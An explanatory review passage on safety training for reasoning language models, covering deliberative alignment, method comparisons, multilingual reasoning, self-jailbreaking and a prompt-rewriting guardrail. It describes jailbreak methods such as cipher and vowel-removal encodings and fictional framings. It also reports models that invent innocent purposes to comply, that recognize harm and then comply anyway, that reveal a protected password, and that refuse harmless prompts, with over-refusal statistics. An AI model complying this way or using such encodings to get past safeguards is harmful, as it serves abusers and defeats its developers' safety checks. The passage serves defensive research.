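Some attacks still worked. One that rewrites a request until it succeeds got harmful answers 68% of the time from the 8-billion-parameter model and 58% from a 70-billion-parameter one. Adding a guideline about invented roles and scenarios to the prompt cut these rates to 14% and 4%, which shows that a developer can correct a reasoning model with a written instruction. The guideline helped models trained on short refusals little or not at all. Wang and colleagues wrote it after examining the successful attacks, so the improvement doesn't show how the models would handle an unfamiliar attack.

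Two methods that train a model's internal representations did better than reasoning training on some tests, without written reasoning. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, persuasive arguments succeeded 26% of the time after reasoning training, but 4% and 2% of the time after training with these methods. Wang and colleagues think developers could combine the approaches. They also found that reasoning training with the larger dataset slightly improved average scores in coding, mathematics and tool use. Those scores don't measure over-refusal, which is a particular concern because every reasoned answer to a harmful request in the training data ended in a refusal.

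### Deliberative alignment

OpenAI used a related method, deliberative alignment, for its o-series reasoning models in 2024. Developers had previously used written safety policies mainly to label examples, which left the model to infer the rules from the labels. Deliberative alignment teaches the model the text of the policy:

1. OpenAI trains a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
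2. It gives a reasoning model safety-related prompts along with the relevant part of the policy, and collects the reasoning and answers. A scoring model with access to the policy filters the results.
3. It removes the policy from the prompts and trains the model on the remaining examples, so that the model learns both the rules and how to apply them.
4. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the scoring model rewards answers that follow the policy.

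No one has to write or label the answers by hand, which could make it easier to cover more formats and languages. Safety data is so narrow partly because human work is expensive.

OpenAI's example of o1 refusing a request in ROT13 shows how the approach is supposed to work. The user asked how to take payments for a pornographic website without the police tracing them, and told o1 to reply in plain text without printing the decoded message. In its hidden reasoning, o1 decoded the request into plain English, noted that the user wanted to avoid the police, checked the policy and refused.

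The reasoning also treats the encoding as a sign that the user is trying to trick the model. That inference is sensible here, but a model that relied on it would also refuse harmless encoded requests, as Llama did in the tests by Zhang and colleagues.

OpenAI reports that o1 resisted jailbreaks better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro while also refusing fewer harmless requests. It also claims "strong generalization to out-of-distribution safety scenarios", meaning situations unlike those in the training data. OpenAI's announcement gives no separate figures for encodings or languages. The comparison also can't isolate the effect of deliberative alignment, because o1 differs from the other models in much more than its safety training.

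Better reasoning about a policy also can't fix a flawed policy. *On Deliberative Alignment* argues that the method helps a model avoid mistakes within a written framework but can make matters worse if the framework is wrong. In the dispute over translating harmful documents, for example, a model that reasons carefully will apply a ban on such translations more consistently, even when the target of a threat needs to know what it says.

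### Reasoning compared with other training methods

*Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) gives a better idea of what reasoning adds because it compares three training methods on the same three pretrained models. Plain training used example answers, reasoning training added an explanation of why each request was safe or harmful, and preference training used pairs of better and worse answers. The table shows attack success rates on two sets of harmful prompts and the refusal rate on harmless prompts that sound harmful. The mixed set has 420 prompts, including plain requests, fictional framings and two encodings, and the jailbreak set has 2,000 prompts.

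| Model and training | Attacks, mixed set | Attacks, jailbreak set | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-3.1-8B, plain | 34.3% | 47.8% | 59.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reasoning | 6.7% | 45.3% | 42.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, preference | 1.2% | 21.8% | 34.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B, plain | 31.0% | 44.2% | 36.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B, reasoning | 7.9% | 38.6% | 0.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B, preference | 0.0% | 3.4% | 31.6% |
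| Qwen3-8B, plain | 7.4% | 35.3% | 62.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning | 4.3% | 36.6% | 24.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, preference | 3.8% | 18.8% | 32.0% |

Reasoning reduced over-refusal in all three models compared with plain training, and almost eliminated it in Gemma. This is the best evidence here that reasoning can make a model more selective as well as more cautious. The researchers counted refusals by searching for standard phrases, which can miss refusals worded unusually, but this is unlikely to explain differences this large.

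Reasoning also greatly reduced successful attacks on the mixed set in Llama and Gemma. On the larger jailbreak set, it helped Gemma a little and made no clear difference to the other two models. Preference training gave lower attack success rates on both sets, but it used different training data, so the method may not account for all of the improvement.

The results on encodings are more limited. The mixed set included 60 prompts in a letter-substitution cipher and 60 with the vowels removed. Before any of this training, attacks in both forms succeeded against Qwen more than 70% of the time. After preference training, only about 16 of the 420 mixed prompts succeeded, but 11 of them had their vowels removed, a success rate of 18% for that form. A low average can therefore hide a weakness in one encoding. After reasoning training, about 18 of the 420 succeeded, so the rate in either encoding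 was at most about 30%. Nguyen and colleagues did not test harmless prompts in these encodings, so Qwen may simply have become more likely to refuse any odd-looking text.

They also looked for a method that makes refusal depend on more than a few components, allows steering towards safety without damaging general ability, and lets developers correct behaviour with small edits. None of the three methods did all of this. Reasoning training came closest to being correctable in Gemma, where adding a refusal direction at certain layers cut the attack rate from 36% to 17% and barely changed exam scores. The same kind of change hardly affected Qwen's attack rate, and in Llama it ruined the exam scores.

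Reasoning makes answers longer and therefore more expensive. Reasoning training can also lower exam scores. Gemma scored about 42% on a 200-question exam after reasoning training, compared with about 53% after plain training, although Qwen scored higher with reasoning.

These results don't rule out a method with all three properties. Nguyen and colleagues tested only models with 8 to 9 billion parameters, and they left combining reasoning with preference training for later work. Deliberative alignment is closer to that combination than to any method they tested, because it trains on reasoned examples and then rewards good answers.

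### Reasoning in other languages

A model that learns to reason about safety in English may not do it as well in Thai. In *Multilingual Safety Alignment Is Not "Just Translate the Prompt"*, a five-week project from early 2026, Al Sahili tested this on a 1.5-billion-parameter model that usually reasoned in the user's language. Al Sahili trained the model on versions of a set of about 1,000 safety examples that included written reasoning, then tested it in English, Thai, Spanish, French and Hindi. The table shows the average share of safe answers on two benchmarks.

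| Training | StrongREJECT | JailbreakBench |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 37.4% | 57.0% |
| English prompts and reasoning | 66.0% | 75.4% |
| Translated prompts, English reasoning | 80.5% | 83.2% |
| Translated prompts and reasoning | 82.6% | 84.2% |

English training already produced a large improvement, so some of the benefit carried over to other languages. Translating the prompts added 14.5 points on StrongREJECT and 7.8 on JailbreakBench. Translating the reasoning as well added only 2.1 and 1.0 points.

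Al Sahili concludes that the language of the reasoning matters, and suggests that training on English reasoning creates a mismatch with how the model reasons in use. The results support translating the prompts much more strongly than translating the reasoning. Differences of one or two points could easily come from chance, translation errors or the automatic judge, and Hindi did not always follow the overall pattern. The model trained on translated reasoning often did better in English too, which suggests that the extra languages helped by adding variety.

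The project didn't measure over-refusal or comprehension, and a model this small may give many unclear answers that count as safe. The project's languages also have far more training text than Yoruba or Amharic. For low-resource languages, a developer would have to choose whether the model reasons in the user's language, which it may write badly, or in English, which requires it to translate the request correctly first.

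### When a model recognizes the harm and complies

The ability to reason does not by itself make a model safer. In *Self-Jailbreaking*, Yong and Bach (2026) found that after harmless training on mathematics or code, reasoning models could reason their way into complying with requests they should refuse. One way was to assume, without evidence, that the user had an innocent purpose. For example, a model asked for a forged doctor's note might assume that the user needs a film prop. This can happen with requests in plain English, so it does not require an unfamiliar format. But a bare JSON field or table gives less context than a sentence, which may leave more room for such assumptions.

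A model can also misjudge a request in its reasoning without inventing anything. In an example from Nguyen and colleagues, a user asked Llama to write misleading social media posts hinting that a public figure was involved in a riot. In its reasoning, Llama described this as creative and persuasive writing and classified it as safe, which led it to give a harmful answer.

In other cases the reasoning identifies the harm and the answer ignores it. Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, looked for this inside several open reasoning models. They trained a simple classifier to predict from a model's activations whether it would refuse:

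refusal score = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*)

Here *h* is the activation at one token, *w* and *b* are values the classifier learns, and σ converts the result to a probability between 0 and 1. In models with weak safety training, the score rose as the model reasoned about a harmful request, stayed high, and then fell sharply at the last few reasoning tokens before the answer. Safer models, such as Qwen3-Thinking, showed little or no drop.

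The high score may partly reflect the subject of the request. The classifier learned from refusals of harmful requests and ordinary answers to harmless ones, so it could have learned to detect harmful topics as well as an intention to refuse. The researchers got stronger evidence by disabling about 3% of the model's attention heads, chosen because they lowered the refusal score. This brought the attack success rate below 10%, so something in those models was suppressing refusals that they could otherwise have given.

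Cutting the reasoning short and forcing the model to answer also increased refusals. Longer reasoning is therefore not always safer, at least in models whose training focused on solving problems. Yin and colleagues found that training on just the examples with the largest drop in refusal score, less than 2% of the available safety data, gave an improvement similar to training on the full set.

Leading commercial models have shown similar failures. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 alongside its own models and found that reasoning models were usually the strongest. But in one jailbreak test, the Claude models did better with reasoning turned off. In another test, Opus 4 recognized an attempt to extract a password it had to protect and decided to return an empty reply, but then revealed the password while explaining that decision. OpenAI warns against drawing sweeping conclusions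 from these tests. In Cartagena and Teixeira's tool-use tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 often acknowledged a risk in its reasoning before making a forbidden call.

For data formats, this means testers should score a model's reasoning and its answer separately. If a model restates a JSON request correctly, labels it harmful and then complies, it may need training that makes its answer match that judgement, like the final check in Safety Reasoning with Guidelines, rather than more safety examples in JSON.

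### Rewriting the request before judging it

A developer can also put the restatement outside the model's reasoning. Broomfield and colleagues propose a "structure rewriting guardrail", which first asks a model to turn the input into a plain English instruction without answering it. If *P* is the original prompt and *C* is the rewriting step, the model then receives:

*P*′ = *C*(*P*)

If the model refuses *P*′, the system can refuse the original request. For the table that asks for a doctor's note, *P*′ might be "Write a fake doctor's note so that the user can skip work on Friday". The method needs no new training and uses the refusals the model already gives in plain English.

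Broomfield and colleagues report that the guardrail significantly improved refusals of harmful inputs without causing over-refusal. Their wider study covered ciphers, Welsh, Tamil, text in images, and requests split across several messages. It did not cover JSON or configuration files, which should be easier to rewrite than ciphers because they keep the original words.

The guardrail works only if the rewritten request *P*′ keeps the meaning of the original request *P*. Broomfield and colleagues used the same model to rewrite and to answer. They recommend a rewriter at least as capable as the main model, which is a practical form of safety-capability parity, because a weaker rewriter could miss a harmful request that the main model understands. Rewriting would probably fail too in a language such as Twi, which Qwen mistook for Wolof.

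Rewriting could also help when a prompt restricts the format of the answer. Llama almost never refused hazardous questions when it had to reply with a single letter, but it refused some of them in open form. Removing the letter-only rule from the prompt would give the model a chance to refuse. Rewriting wouldn't help if the rewriter kept the rule as part of the user's intent.

Requests that include long documents are harder to restate. Suppose a moderator asks for a translation of a long threat. A short restatement such as "translate a threatening message" leaves out the text, so the model can't tell whether the threat contains dangerous instructions. A restatement that includes the whole text hardly simplifies the request. The rewriter could also refuse to process the threat, or follow a command hidden in it.

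The main advantage over internal reasoning is that a developer can inspect *P*′ and use ordinary software to enforce the decision. Once the model has refused *P*′, the system can withhold the answer or block the tool call, so the model cannot go on to comply with the original request. This requires at least one extra model call for each message, and a mistake in the rewriting can turn a harmless request into a refusal. A company that processes large volumes of JSON could limit these drawbacks by rewriting only the fields that contain free text, but it would then have to check that harmful requests were not spread across the other fields.
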